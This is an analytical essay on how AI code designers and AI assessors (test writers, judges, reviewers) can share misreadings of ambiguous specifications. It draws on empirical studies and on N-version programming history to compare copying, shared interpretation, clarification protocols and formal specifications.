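The researchers then compared two ways of writing tests. In the first, which imitates a normal session with a coding assistant, the model received the description, then the faulty program as its own reply, then the user's request for tests. In the second, the same model wrote tests from the description alone in a new session. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program.

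Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The difference was statistically significant for all five models and ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. If seeing the code never helped a model find a fault it would otherwise have missed, copying prevented 44% of detections, which would make c about 0.44.

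A further comparison used only new sessions, so a long conversation can't explain the whole effect. When models saw both the description and the faulty program, detection was 13.2 points lower on average than with the description alone. It was only 1.9 points higher than with the program alone, and that gain was not significant for any model. Once the models could see the code, they apparently made little use of the description they were supposed to check it against.

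Asking the models to work more carefully did not solve the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues had them summarise the code first, reason step by step, or answer questions that checked their own tests. Each time, fault detection stayed roughly 13 to 16 points below that of tests written from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work, compared with 4,374 from the description, but still found fewer faults. The description-only tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code for every model, so code coverage doesn't explain the difference either.

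The expected values in the tests probably repeat the misreading. The researchers also recorded how often a test used an input on which the faulty program and the reference program gave different outputs, whatever value the test expected. Tests written from the description often did worst on this measure, although they detected the most faults. So the tests written with the code in view seem to have reached the faulty behaviour at least as often but expected the wrong result, which is consistent with copying the expected values from the code's behaviour. Konstantinou and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the quality of the expected values, but did not measure it directly.

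### What the separate tests missed

The models missed 75% of the faults even when they had not seen the code. A shared misreading of the specification may not explain all of these misses, even though the same model had written the program, because a test can miss a fault for several reasons. Running each test on both programs would reveal those reasons.

| Faulty program | Reference program | What the result means |
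|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test detects the fault |
| Passes | Fails | The test expects the faulty program's wrong behaviour |
| Fails | Fails | The test expects something that neither program does |
| Passes | Passes | The test does not expose the difference |

Only the second row shows a repeated error. A high count in that row for tests written without the code would be good evidence that the designer and the assessor read the specification the same way, though some of those errors could be shared mistakes in arithmetic or geometry. The published detection rate combines the last three rows, so it sets an upper limit of 75% on shared readings in these tasks but no useful lower limit.

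The real figure could be far below the limit. The researchers chose faults that few reference tests exposed, so many of the models' tests probably never tried the inputs needed to expose them. In Liu and colleagues' data-table tasks, missing tests were far more common than tests that repeated the program's incorrect logic.

The selection of faults may also have removed the clearest misreadings. Suppose a specification says to remove duplicates from a list, meaning that one copy of each number should stay. A program that deletes every copy of any repeated number fails on every list that contains one. If more than half of the reference tests use such lists, the researchers would have dropped the program as too easy to detect. But a model that misread the requirement once might well misread it again when writing tests, and the fault would then be hard for that model to detect. Faults that appear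 only on a few unusual inputs are more likely to be oversights than misreadings of a central requirement, but Konstantinou and colleagues did not sort the faults into these two kinds.

For the MBPP tasks, the test writer also received versions of the description that left out information, used vaguer words or changed the sentence structure and formatting. Tests based on these versions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with both the original description and the code. For some models, they even detected more than tests based on the original description alone.

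This supports hiding the code even when the description is poor, but it provides little evidence about how a designer and an assessor handle the same ambiguous text. Only the instructions for writing tests changed, and the faulty programs apparently still came from the original descriptions, so the designer and the assessor were reading different texts. Konstantinou and colleagues warn in their conclusion that code and tests may "converge to the same incorrect interpretation" of an ambiguous description. That is plausible, but testing it would have required giving the vague version to both the designer and the assessor and judging the results by the original author's intention.

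The separation in this experiment was also limited, because the same model wrote each faulty program and its description-only test. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, this is the worst case for readers with given error rates. Starting a new session hides the code from the model but doesn't change how it tends to interpret descriptions. Tests written by another developer's model, without access to the code, would show how much of the remaining 75% depends on which model reads the description.

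### Reviewers who see the code and the requirement

An AI assessor can also read a program and say whether it meets the requirement, without writing or running any tests. The assessor has to see the code to do this, which makes it hard to avoid copying the designer's misreading.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 2,686 functions in Java and Python. The same eight models had written all of the functions except the human-written reference solutions. Each judge saw a description of the task, the function's name and inputs, and the code. The researchers then compared the verdicts with the results of running the benchmark's tests.

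They first had to check the benchmark's tests, and they discarded 86 of the 460 problems, nearly one in five. In 59, the reference solution failed its own tests. In the other 27, a function that did nothing, or only returned a fixed value, passed. These checks could catch only gross defects, so they would have missed a test that enforced one of two reasonable readings of the specification.

The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and 35% of the wrong Python ones. It rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones. All eight judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

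To find out why the judges were wrong, the researchers inspected 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections by each judge. A false acceptance is a function that the judge calls correct but that fails the tests. The researchers attributed 27% of the false acceptances to ambiguous requirement text. In another 37%, the judge overlooked wrong behaviour, such as a missing check that the description explicitly asked for, and in 32% it did not know about other code that the function needed to use.

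The 27%, or about 32 of 120 cases, is the closest these studies come to a count of ambiguities that misled both an AI designer and an AI assessor. In each case, a designer wrote code that did not do what the tests required, and a judge found that code consistent with the description. Crupi and colleagues thought it unfair to call these failures of the judge, because the description did not make clear what the code should do.

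That points to a third explanation besides common reading and copying. If a requirement allows two readings, a reviewer may recognise both and accept a program that follows either. The same reviewer might have chosen the intended reading if asked for its own interpretation. It doesn't have to choose when asked only whether the code satisfies the description, but it does when asked for the expected output on a particular input, and its answer can then differ from the program's output.

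The 27% also doesn't measure the chance that an assessor will repeat a misreading. Estimating that chance would require knowing how many ambiguous requirements the designers misread and how many of those errors the judges caught. The sample included 15 acceptances from every judge, regardless of how reliable the judge was. One small model accepted 79% of the wrong Java functions and 82% of the correct ones, so its approval of a misread requirement is almost no evidence of how it understood the text.

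If models differed strongly in how they read specifications, each judge should have been more lenient with its own code than with code by others. Among the judges reliable enough to compare, only GPT-4-turbo was more lenient, and only negligibly. This fits the evidence from Yang and colleagues that ambiguity adds no more conflict between different models than within a single model. But the comparison covered all the functions, most of which may have had unambiguous requirements, so the average could have hidden a preference limited to ambiguous ones.

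AI judges may also be worse at noticing the errors AI designers actually make than at noticing artificial ones. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and made a small random change to each to introduce a bug. Each model then rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. By contrast, GPT-4-turbo had caught only 50% of the incorrect Java functions that models had written themselves.

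Part of the difference has a simpler explanation, because the altered functions came from problems that both judges had already assessed correctly, and those were probably easier. GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the Java functions after the researchers had rewritten them without changing their behavior, so some of its rejections had nothing to do with the bugs. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge an assessor only by its performance on planted bugs. A random change usually makes the code do something no reader would expect from the description, whereas a misreading produces code that looks sensible to anyone who reads the description the same way.

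### Why rejecting correct code is a different failure

More recent AI reviewers have a reputation for being too strict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models (GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1) on more than 700 tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. When asked for a simple yes or no, the models rejected between 25% and 75% of the correct programs, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

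Asking the assessor for more detail often led it to reject more correct programs. On the 164 HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 120 when it also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0.

AI assessors could reject many correct programs, as in these results, and still repeat the designer's misreadings. A false rejection occurs when the assessor is wrong about a correct program, and a shared misreading occurs when the designer and assessor are wrong in the same way, so a high rate of one doesn't imply a low rate of the other. Suppose a designer misreads the requirement in 10 of 100 programs. An assessor could reject 40 of the 90 correct programs for imaginary faults and still approve the other 10 because it misreads their requirements as the designer did.

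A strict reviewer will also reject some misread programs by chance. If it rejected 73% of all programs at random, it would reject 73% of those based on a shared misreading, without understanding the requirements. Its objections would not help anyone find the errors, even though the reviewer would appear vigilant.

With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, 79% of the programs GPT-4o rejected in the yes-or-no format were buggy. When it had to explain and fix its objections, the figure dropped to 58%, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A team that must investigate every objection will probably start to ignore them, including the few that concern a real misreading.

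The low rate of false acceptance also can't show whether a reviewer would accept a plausible misreading, because the bugs did not come from a designer's attempt to follow the description. Jin and Chen took their buggy programs from existing collections, where a typical bug is a missing step, a wrong operator or a wrong variable. Even with these bugs, the rate on the yes-or-no question varied with the model and the tasks, from 2% for GPT-4o on HumanEval to 40% for Mistral Small on QuixBugs, a collection of faulty algorithms.

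The reviewers' reasons for rejecting correct code are more relevant to misreading. The researchers classed 11.7% of 4,190 explanations as misreadings of the description and 14.1% as objections based on a requirement that the reviewer had added. In the largest group, 48.2%, the reviewers claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail.

About a quarter of the false rejections therefore involved a reviewer who misunderstood what the text asked for. The programs under review were correct, so they did not share these misreadings, but the rejections show that AI assessors misread even short, standard descriptions. If several models misread the same descriptions in the same way, a designer based on one of them might well make the same error, and assessors based on the others would miss it. All five reviewers assessed the same tasks, so researchers could check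 whether the 492 explanations classed as misreadings cluster on particular sentences, although an explanation may not give the real reason for a verdict.

Jin and Chen suggest filtering out false alarms by running both the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix on the available tests. This works if the tests reflect what the author meant. If an AI model has written additional tests from the same description, those may also contain a misreading. The comparison is still useful because any input on which the original and the fix give different outputs is a concrete example to ask the author about.

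### Two precedents from human programmers

Researchers had already studied whether human assessors should see the code. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) asked 24 programmers to write self-checks for the missile-interceptor problem. A self-check is code inside a program that looks for errors while the program runs. Each programmer first prepared checks from the specification alone, then received an existing program and added checks to it.

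Checks based on the specification were generally more effective when combined with checks based on the code. The programmers also found faults that a vote among 28 versions had missed on a million inputs, partly because their checks could examine intermediate results as well as the final output. Like the AI reviewers, the programmers raised many false alarms, and some were much better at the task than others.

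The AI experiment, in which seeing the code made tests worse, may have had a different result because of the order of work. The programmers had settled on a reading of the specification before they saw the program, and afterwards they only added checks. Konstantinou and colleagues did not try this order. An AI assessor could write its tests from the specification, save them where it can't change them, and only then look at the code for risky inputs to test as well. This would keep the benefit of a separate reading of the specification.

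How a team responds to a disagreement also matters. Bishop notes that in the 1990 study, back-to-back testing found 18 of 27 faults, the same number as more laborious methods. The study counted a fault as found only if a majority vote identified the faulty program, so two programs with the same fault could outvote a correct one. In the follow-up to PODS, the reactor-protection experiment, the researchers examined all three programs after any disagreement and found 31 of 33 faults. Bishop thinks this difference may partly explain the better result, though the follow-up team also retested its programs after every repair.

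In the follow-up, the researchers also compared their final programs with those from the original experiment, which they had regarded as perfect, and found that the original programs shared a fault. According to Bishop, an incorrect acceptance test had caused it. He doesn't explain how, but most likely the teams had made their programs satisfy the test. The error would then have passed from the assessor to the designers, the reverse of what happens when an AI model writes tests to match faulty code.

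AI coding tools that write tests first carry the same risk. In the arrangement that Konstantinou and colleagues call test-driven, the designer never saw the tests, so a misreading in a test could not affect the program. In ordinary test-driven development, however, the designer has to make the program pass the tests. If the tests cover every requirement and the designer always complies, the program follows the assessor's reading. At the error rates assumed earlier, it would then be wrong on 6.9% of requirements, as many as if the designer had worked without an assessor. This would fall to the 3.6% that both misread if the designer did not see the tests until the program was finished and the specification's author settled each disagreement.

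## The case for clarifying requirements before anything is built

If a specification's author can settle a disagreement about its meaning after the program is finished, they can often settle it before anyone starts writing code. Settling it early saves the work of rebuilding a program that follows the wrong reading, and it doesn't depend on a test that happens to include an input exposing the disagreement. In the valve example, an author who adds "the pair of sensors may change" helps every later designer and assessor, including those who would never have thought to test a change of sensors.

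The difficulty is knowing which sentences need this treatment. Readers' questions point to some of them, and programs that behave differently point to others.

### Questions to a coordinator

In N-version programming, programmers send written questions about the specification to a coordinating team. According to Avizienis, this team evaluates the questions with help from expert consultants and stores every message. If two programs turn out to have related faults, the researchers can search the messages for a "fault leak", an exchange that passed a mistake from one team to another.

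*A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) includes a draft of similar rules for the NASA experiment. Programmers would sit through three presentations without asking anything, a restriction that, in the draft's words, "seems a little extreme", and would then send their questions by electronic mail. If a question revealed a flaw in the specification, the experimenters would send the correction to all programmers at all sites. A private answer would help only the team that asked, while another team might carry on with the wrong reading because it hadn't noticed that there was a choice.

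Sending a correction doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. The two shared specification faults in the six-language flight-control experiment at Los Angeles came from an illegible passage and a missed change, so the teams needed a readable, current copy of the specification rather than a better explanation. In the procedure Bishop describes, the coordinator deals with this by sending each revision to all the teams and then checking that they have acted on it.

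With an AI designer, the simplest way to follow up may be to discard the program and start a new session with the corrected text. A model that still has its old program in its context might copy the old behaviour, as the models in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues seem to have done when they wrote tests.

### How much of the improvement the protocol explains

The Los Angeles experiment had far fewer shared faults than the earlier KFK reactor experiment. KFK's three versions form three pairs and had ten shared faults, or 3.3 per pair. The six Los Angeles versions form 15 pairs and had two shared faults, or 0.13 per pair. However, the two problems differed in size and difficulty, and some of the ten KFK faults may not have come from the specification.

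In the next experiment, by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, no specification fault survived acceptance testing, and the teams also asked far fewer questions. Bishop gives an average of 11 questions per team, which makes about 165 across 15 teams. For the NASA experiment he gives an average of 150, which makes about 3,000 across 20 teams, and he says the coordinator became overloaded.

A good protocol can't be the only reason there were so few questions. Lyu and He (1993) explain in *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* that the 40 students in the Iowa experiment worked from the revised specification of an automatic aircraft-landing problem. The earlier revision had probably settled many points they would otherwise have asked about. One group's questions seem to have improved the text for the next group, which is evidence for clarification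 but weaker evidence for the protocol.

Testing could also explain why the Iowa programs had so few faults. They went through two acceptance tests, which Bishop calls far more extensive than those in earlier experiments. The programs had about 0.5 faults per thousand lines of code after the first test and about 0.05 after the second, and the number of fault-free programs rose from 7 to 11 out of 12. The protocol didn't change between the two tests, so it can't explain that tenfold drop. It is fairer to compare the 0.5 figure with the NASA programs' rate of roughly 1 fault per thousand lines, and even that difference may be partly due to the first test.

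Testing is a less certain explanation for the absence of specification faults. At KFK, most of these faults remained after acceptance testing. In the NASA experiment, the two shared faults that *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* classed as difficult both came from ambiguities, so ordinary testing might not have caught them. A clearer text, a better protocol or tests that reflected what the author meant could each explain the Iowa result, and most likely all three contributed.

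### When the answer is wrong

If the coordinator sends every team the same wrong answer, careful designers and assessors will all follow it, and that single mistake becomes a common-mode fault. Something similar happened in PODS, where an incorrect acceptance test led the teams to the same fault.

Suppose a designer and an assessor each independently misread a requirement in the same way with probability r, and a coordinator who answers a question about it gives that same wrong reading with probability w. If nobody asks, the two share the misreading with probability r². If the coordinator sends the answer to both and they follow it, that probability becomes w. Sending the answer to both therefore reduces shared misreadings only if w is less than r².

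This condition is easy to meet for a troublesome requirement with r = 0.6, because the answer can be wrong up to 36% of the time. If r = 0.1, the answer has to be right more than 99% of the time. A hurried answer about a sentence that most people would have understood anyway can therefore do more harm than good, which is a concern when a coordinator has 3,000 questions to answer.

If only the designer receives the answer, the designer and assessor share the misreading with probability wr, because the coordinator has to be wrong and the assessor also has to misread the original text. With r = 0.6 and w = 0.05, that probability is 3%, compared with 5% if both receive the answer. However, 57% of the time the designer will be right and the assessor wrong, and each of these false alarms requires the author to explain the requirement again. That may be worthwhile for a safety-critical requirement,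 but doing it for every question would soon exhaust the author's patience.

A safeguard that takes less work is to answer with a worked example and have someone check it. Even examples in published papers can be wrong. Yang and colleagues illustrate the two meanings of "pattern" with a function that keeps only the strings containing a given pattern, which could be literal text or a regular expression (a code for a family of strings). They expect the regular expression "a*" to keep "aaa", "aa" and "a" but not "b". In fact, "a*" means any number of a's, including none, so the search succeeds in every string, and running the example would have shown that it keeps "b" too.

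### Finding ambiguities by comparing programs

People don't usually ask for clarification of a requirement they think they understand. AI models can help find some of the requirements that need clarifying, because they can easily write several programs from the same requirement, and those programs may differ even when no reader has expressed any doubt.

A requirement is ambiguous if two plausible readings of it give different outputs on at least one input. Nobody has a complete list of the readings, so a tool samples them by having a model write several programs from the requirement in separate sessions. The tool runs the programs on the same inputs and groups those with identical outputs. If there is more than one group, the tool finds an input on which the groups differ and uses it to write a clarifying question.

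Suppose a model writes five programs from the original valve requirement, and the tool runs them on three inputs.

| Sensor readings | Programs 1, 2 and 4 | Programs 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors 1 and 2 high for five seconds | Valve closes | Valve closes |
| Only sensor 2 high for five seconds | Valve stays open | Valve stays open |
| Sensor 2 high for five seconds, sensor 1 for the first three and sensor 3 for the last two | Valve stays open | Valve closes |

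The programs agree on the first two inputs but split into two groups on the third, so the tool can ask the author: "If sensor 1 drops after three seconds and sensor 3 rises at the same moment, should the valve close at five seconds?" This is easier to answer than a general question about whether the sentence is clear. The author can also add the example and its answer to the specification, where they will guide the designer and give the assessor an expected value.

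A split may also come from a coding error. Program 5, for example, might follow the wrong reading but have a bug that closes the valve too early. It is still worth asking the requirement's author, whose answer will show which output is right. Running the method again on the clarified requirement then helps identify the cause. If all the new programs agree with the author, the original wording probably caused the split. If they still differ, the more likely cause is that the task is hard to program, and rewriting the requirement further may not help.

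The method fails if every input gives the same result under both readings. In the "pattern" example, a tool that tried only ordinary words like "abc" would find no difference and so would not ask which reading was meant. It would have to try a search like "a.c", which matches "abc" only if the pattern is a regular expression, where the dot stands for any character.

It also fails if all the programs follow the same reading. When a model chooses the wrong reading of a requirement 60% of the time, five programs have a 91% chance of including both readings. At 90%, the chance is 41% with five programs and 88% with twenty. At 99%, even twenty programs have only an 18% chance of including both.

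### How many ambiguities this finds

The conflict rates in the study by Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well the method works. Each single-model rate is the share of conflicting pairs among the ten pairs that five programs make. The smallest possible split is four programs against one, which makes four pairs conflict, so any requirement that caused a split has a conflict rate between 40% and 100%.

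DeepSeek-V3's average conflict rate on the ambiguous HumanEval+ requirements was 17.45%. This means that between 17% and 44% of those requirements caused a split. The lower figure assumes every split was as large as possible, and the higher one (17.45/40) assumes every split was as small as possible. For the clear requirements, the average conflict rate was 6.83%, so between 7% and 17% of them caused a split.

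A simpler method is to ask the model whether a requirement is ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3 flagged about 76% of the ambiguous requirements, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 63% of the clear ones. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to a specification with 100 requirements, ten of them ambiguous.

| Method | Ambiguous requirements flagged | Clear requirements flagged | Ambiguities found among 10 | False alarms among 90 |
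|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | 76% | 63% | About 8 | About 57 |
| Compare five programs | 17% to 44% | 7% to 17% | 2 to 4 | 6 to 15 |

Asking the model finds more ambiguities, but the author would have to go through 65 questions to find eight ambiguities. Comparing programs leads to far fewer questions but misses more than half of the ambiguities. Its false alarms are more useful, though, because when programs disagree over a clear requirement, at least one of them usually has a bug.

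The figures probably underestimate what a purpose-built tool could do. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether each program passed each test, so two programs that failed a test with different outputs counted as agreeing. The original task writers had also chosen the tests to check correct behaviour, not to separate rival readings. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, and current models may recognise ambiguity better.

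A model can recognize that a requirement is ambiguous and still fail to write a good question about it. Yang and colleagues also found that the four better models they tested offered plausible readings or options for clarification for 14% to 63% of the ambiguous requirements in the sets that experts had checked. The proportion was highest on BigCodeBench tasks where a phrase had two meanings and lowest on those where the grammar was unclear. For a requirement to shift the digits of a number "in a direction", GPT-4 identified the phrase that caused the problem but didn't suggest asking whether the direction was left or right.

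### What a perfect answer would be worth

Yang and colleagues tested each task with both clear and ambiguous wording, so the difference in pass rates shows roughly how much a perfect clarification could gain. On the BigCodeBench tasks, pass rates usually fell most when a phrase had two meanings. On the HumanEval+ tasks, they fell most for five of the six models when the rewritten requirement left out a detail. The six models' programs passed all the HumanEval+ tests 68.5% of the time on average with the clear text and 59.6% with the incomplete text. Supplying the missing details would therefore raise the pass rate by about 9 percentage points on average, ranging from 4 points for DeepSeek-R1, the newest of the models, to nearly 13 for GPT-4.

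A user who could always pick the best of five programs written from the incomplete text would get a correct one 68.3% of the time, almost the same rate as for a single program written from the clear text. With five programs from the clear text, the rate would be 77.9%, so a gap remained between the two texts even when more programs were generated.

At least one of DeepSeek-V3's five programs was correct in 139 of the 164 tasks with the clear text, but in only 119 with the incomplete text. In about twenty tasks, then, the model could write the intended program but never did so when a detail was missing. A question that offers only the behaviours of the five programs would not include the right answer for these tasks, so the user needs the option to reply that all of them are wrong and explain why.

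### Who answers the question

Systems for clarifying requirements get the missing information from different sources. ClarifyGPT (Mu and colleagues, 2024), one of the interactive systems Yang and colleagues mention, asks the user questions. TiCoder (Fakhoury and colleagues) also relies on the user but asks about tests, so the user only has to judge whether an example shows the intended behaviour. SpecFix (Jia and colleagues, 2025) repairs ambiguous descriptions automatically.

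Having a model rewrite an ambiguous requirement is convenient, but the model has to choose one of the readings. It may choose correctly if the author's examples or the rest of the document make the intention clear. Otherwise it can only guess, and readers won't be able to tell from the rewritten text that it guessed.

Consider a simple tool that has a model write five programs, takes the reading that most of them follow and rewrites the requirement to match. Suppose each program has an independent 20% chance of misreading the original requirement. Most of the five will be wrong about 6% of the time, so the rewrite reduces the designer's error rate from 20% to 6%. But if the assessor also works from the rewritten text, it will share all of those errors and miss them. Without the rewrite, the designer and an assessor of the same kind would share a misreading only 4% of the time, so fewer errors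 would get past the check.

For a requirement that the model misreads 60% of the time, the rewrite makes a shared misreading more likely. The designer and assessor share the wrong reading 36% of the time when they work from the original text, but 68% of the time when they work from the rewrite, because both adopt the wrong reading whenever the rewrite contains it.

Giving the assessor the original text instead restores some protection. The designer and assessor would share a misreading only about 1% of the time in the first case, but 41% of the time in the second, which is still worse than leaving the text alone. Having the author approve each rewrite would help in both cases, provided the author looks at an example on which the readings differ and doesn't just check that the new sentence sounds reasonable.

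### Choosing which requirements to check first

An author who can't examine every requirement should begin with those that would cause the most trouble if everyone got them wrong. *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity* (Voas and Kassab, 1997) proposed finding them by deliberately introducing the same error into several versions.

The method starts with a set of working versions and a voter. The analysts run the versions on an input and record the majority output. They then choose a requirement and find the value that each version calculates to implement it. They raise or lower that value by up to 50% in one randomly selected version, then add the same difference to the value in every other version. If the majority output changes, the system is sensitive to an error in that requirement, at least on that input. They repeat this for many inputs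 and count how often the majority output changes for each requirement.

Voas and Kassab describe a specification that tells programmers to calculate altitude by adding two numbers when they should subtract one from the other. They simulate the error by adding the same difference to every version's result. If the difference is −30, a version that had calculated an altitude of 40 now has 10, and one that had 500 now has 470. They do this instead of giving every version the same value, to preserve whatever variety the versions already have.

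For the valve, the analysts might subtract two seconds from each program's record of how long two sensors have been high. If the sensors stay high for six seconds, the programs count only four, and the valve wrongly stays open. If the sensors stay high for a minute, the valve still closes, but later. How much the error matters depends on which situation is more common in the plant.

A second form of the method makes the change in only some of the versions, to simulate programmers reading an ambiguous requirement differently. With five versions and a majority vote, an error in one or two need not change the result. The first form makes the change in every version, so it is closer to a misreading that a designer and an assessor share.

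### The traffic-light trial

Voas and Kassab tried the first form on five student programs that controlled the traffic lights at a junction. They paired each of 11 requirements, such as giving eastbound traffic a red light, with each of 510 inputs, which made 5,610 combinations. They used only the 69% in which the five programs produced a majority output before the simulated error was introduced. The error changed the vote in 23% of those, or roughly 890 cases.

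The most sensitive requirement was the red light for eastbound traffic, which accounted for 164 changed votes, about twice the average of 81. Voas and Kassab thought this was because the case of cars arriving at several sensors at once had confused some programming teams. The inputs also tested this requirement more often than others, so the ranking may not hold for real traffic if the inputs didn't represent it.

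The researchers called the system a toy example and said they had been unable to obtain a real safety-critical one. Leaving out the 31% of cases without a majority may also have removed useful information. When five programs written from the same text don't produce a majority, several readers may have interpreted a requirement differently. A tool for comparing programs would turn these cases into questions.

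The simulated errors are also unlike most misreadings. Adding a fixed amount to a number imitates a wrong threshold fairly well, but it isn't much like letting the pair of sensors change. Voas and Kassab could not easily simulate omissions, and the trial did not include the version of the method designed for ambiguities. In a companion paper, *Reducing Uncertainty About Common-Mode Failures*, Voas, Ghosh and colleagues gave "no warranties" that the values they injected were representative. Their own trial simulated unrelated programming mistakes in three traffic-light programs, so it provides no further evidence about specifications.

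Voas and colleagues describe the specification method as a sensitivity analysis. It estimates how much an error in a requirement would matter, but not how likely readers are to make it, and a team needs both estimates to set priorities. Suppose a designer and an assessor each independently misread one requirement with probability 0.6, and the error changes the output on 1% of inputs. They each misread another with probability 0.3, and that error changes the output on 20% of inputs. On average, the first requirement leads to a shared wrong output on 0.36% of inputs (0.6² × 0.01), and the second on 1.8% (0.3² × 0.2). The specification's author should clarify the second requirement first, although it is misread less often.

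Voas and Kassab regretted that they could do their analysis only after the versions were finished, and wrote that they didn't know how to do it earlier. With AI coding tools, a team could generate several trial programs from a draft specification, use them to look for splits and sensitive requirements, and discard them before the real work begins. Someone would still have to find where each program implements each requirement. In Voas and Kassab's trial, the students received a modified specification that made this easier to do by hand.

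## The misreadings that clarification does not reach

When nearly everyone misreads a requirement in the same way, readers may not ask about it and trial programs may not differ over it. Suppose each of k programs independently follows the unintended reading with probability r. The probability that all of them follow it is rᵏ. With five programs, this is 8% if r = 0.6 but 77% if r = 0.95.

| Chance of misreading, r | Two programs disagree | All five are right | All five are wrong |
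|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 77% | Almost never |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | Almost never | 77% |

Five programs agree equally often on a sentence that 95% of readers read correctly and on one that 95% misread, so the top and bottom rows look the same to anyone who doesn't know what the author meant.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) proved a general form of this limit in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*. When two programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong, so the chance of a disagreement is at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong. The disagreement rate therefore gives a lower bound on the error rate but no upper bound. In the bottom row, a disagreement rate of 9.5% proves only that programs are wrong at least 4.75% of the time, when the true figure is 95%.

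Valentin and colleagues tested the idea with 16 models on two collections of short programming tasks. With ten programs per task, disagreements among the programs revealed about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. On most of the others, all ten programs presumably gave the same wrong outputs. Generating fifty programs raised the detection rate by only 8 percentage points. If a model made the same error 90% of the time, ten programs would all make it in 35% of cases, but fifty would do so in only 0.5%. On the tasks that still went undetected with fifty programs, the model therefore probably made the same error almost every time. The researchers counted errors of every kind, so some of these may have come from difficult problems rather than misreadings.

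Some clarification tools have this limit by design. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a tool that translates requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal notation for how signals such as sensor readings change over time. The tool has a model translate an ambiguous requirement several times, and it can ask the user only about points where the translations differ. This spares the user irrelevant questions. But if every translation of the valve requirement demanded the same two sensors throughout, the tool would not ask whether the pair may change.

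### When a model answers for the author

Even a well-chosen question is useful only if whoever answers it knows what the author meant. Studies of clarification often have a model play the user and give that model the intention in writing. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), the simulated user answers from a detailed requirements document that people have validated. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the researchers tell the simulated user which reading it "meant". This is a reasonable way to test how well another model asks questions, but it doesn't show what would happen if a development team let a model answer for the author with only the specification to go on.

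An answer sent to both the designer and the assessor reduces shared misreadings only if it is wrong less often than r². A model of the same kind would be wrong with probability r, which is larger than r², so asking it makes a shared misreading more likely. At r = 0.6 the chance rises from 36% to 60%, and at r = 0.95 from 90% to 95%. The project would also have a record suggesting that someone had settled the point.

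A written intention can also have gaps. The simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* must reply "That is irrelevant" if its background information doesn't answer a question. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) restricts the simulated user to a fixed set of preferences, because unrestricted simulated users tend to invent behaviour. If those preferences don't cover a question, the simulated user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment". Suppose the written intention for the valve mentions two sensors and five seconds but not a change of pair. Someone who asks about the change would get one of these replies and go back to their default reading. A plant engineer would be more likely to realise that the question matters.

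### A misreading in formal language

A formal specification states requirements in a mathematical language, so that a computer can check a proof that a program meets them. It removes ambiguity, but whoever writes it has to choose a reading first. The valve requirement has two formal versions, which in plain English are:

- There is a pair of sensors that are both above 100 at every moment of the five seconds.
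- At every moment of the five seconds, there is a pair of sensors that are both above 100.

The two versions differ only in the order of "there is" and "every". A model that misreads the original sentence will write the version with a fixed pair, and a successful proof will then guarantee that the program follows the wrong reading on every input.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, had AI models translate 3,037 programming problems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each translation states what counts as a correct output twice, once for clarity and once in a form that a computer can run on test cases. The researchers proved that the two statements agreed for every problem, after repairing errors they found in 31.

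One of the researchers also compared 300 of the problems with their original descriptions by hand. This review and a later proof revealed errors in 22 (7.3%), some in the specifications and some in the programs, although all had passed the test cases and the AI judges. Over the whole project, 14 of the 300 problems turned out to have had an error in the specification. In 9 of those, the researchers had already proved that the two statements agreed. The proofs were sound, but the models had written the runnable statement from the other one, so it repeated any misreading.

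The human reviewer also missed two specification errors that proof attempts later exposed. In one, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently than a person naturally would, so the specification rejected every output.

The errors were less serious in specifications by the two models that Wang, Yuan and colleagues had trained for the task. Two reviewers checked 100 of these specifications that had passed the automatic tests and found errors in 10. All 10 left out a limit on the permitted inputs, and none misdescribed the correct output. A missing input limit makes a specification stricter than necessary, so it is more likely to reject a correct program than to accept a faulty one. However, these were short, precise contest problems, and the test cases came from existing reference solutions, which ordinary projects don't have.

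*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) found higher error rates on 581 contest problems. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of them, and the other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. Models often failed even on problems for which they could write a correct program. When a model judged the specifications in place of the tests, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

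Not all of these failures are misreadings. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) sorted a sample of incorrect output conditions written by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and found that 54% misused the specification language or its functions. Another 34% required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported, which is closer to a misreading.

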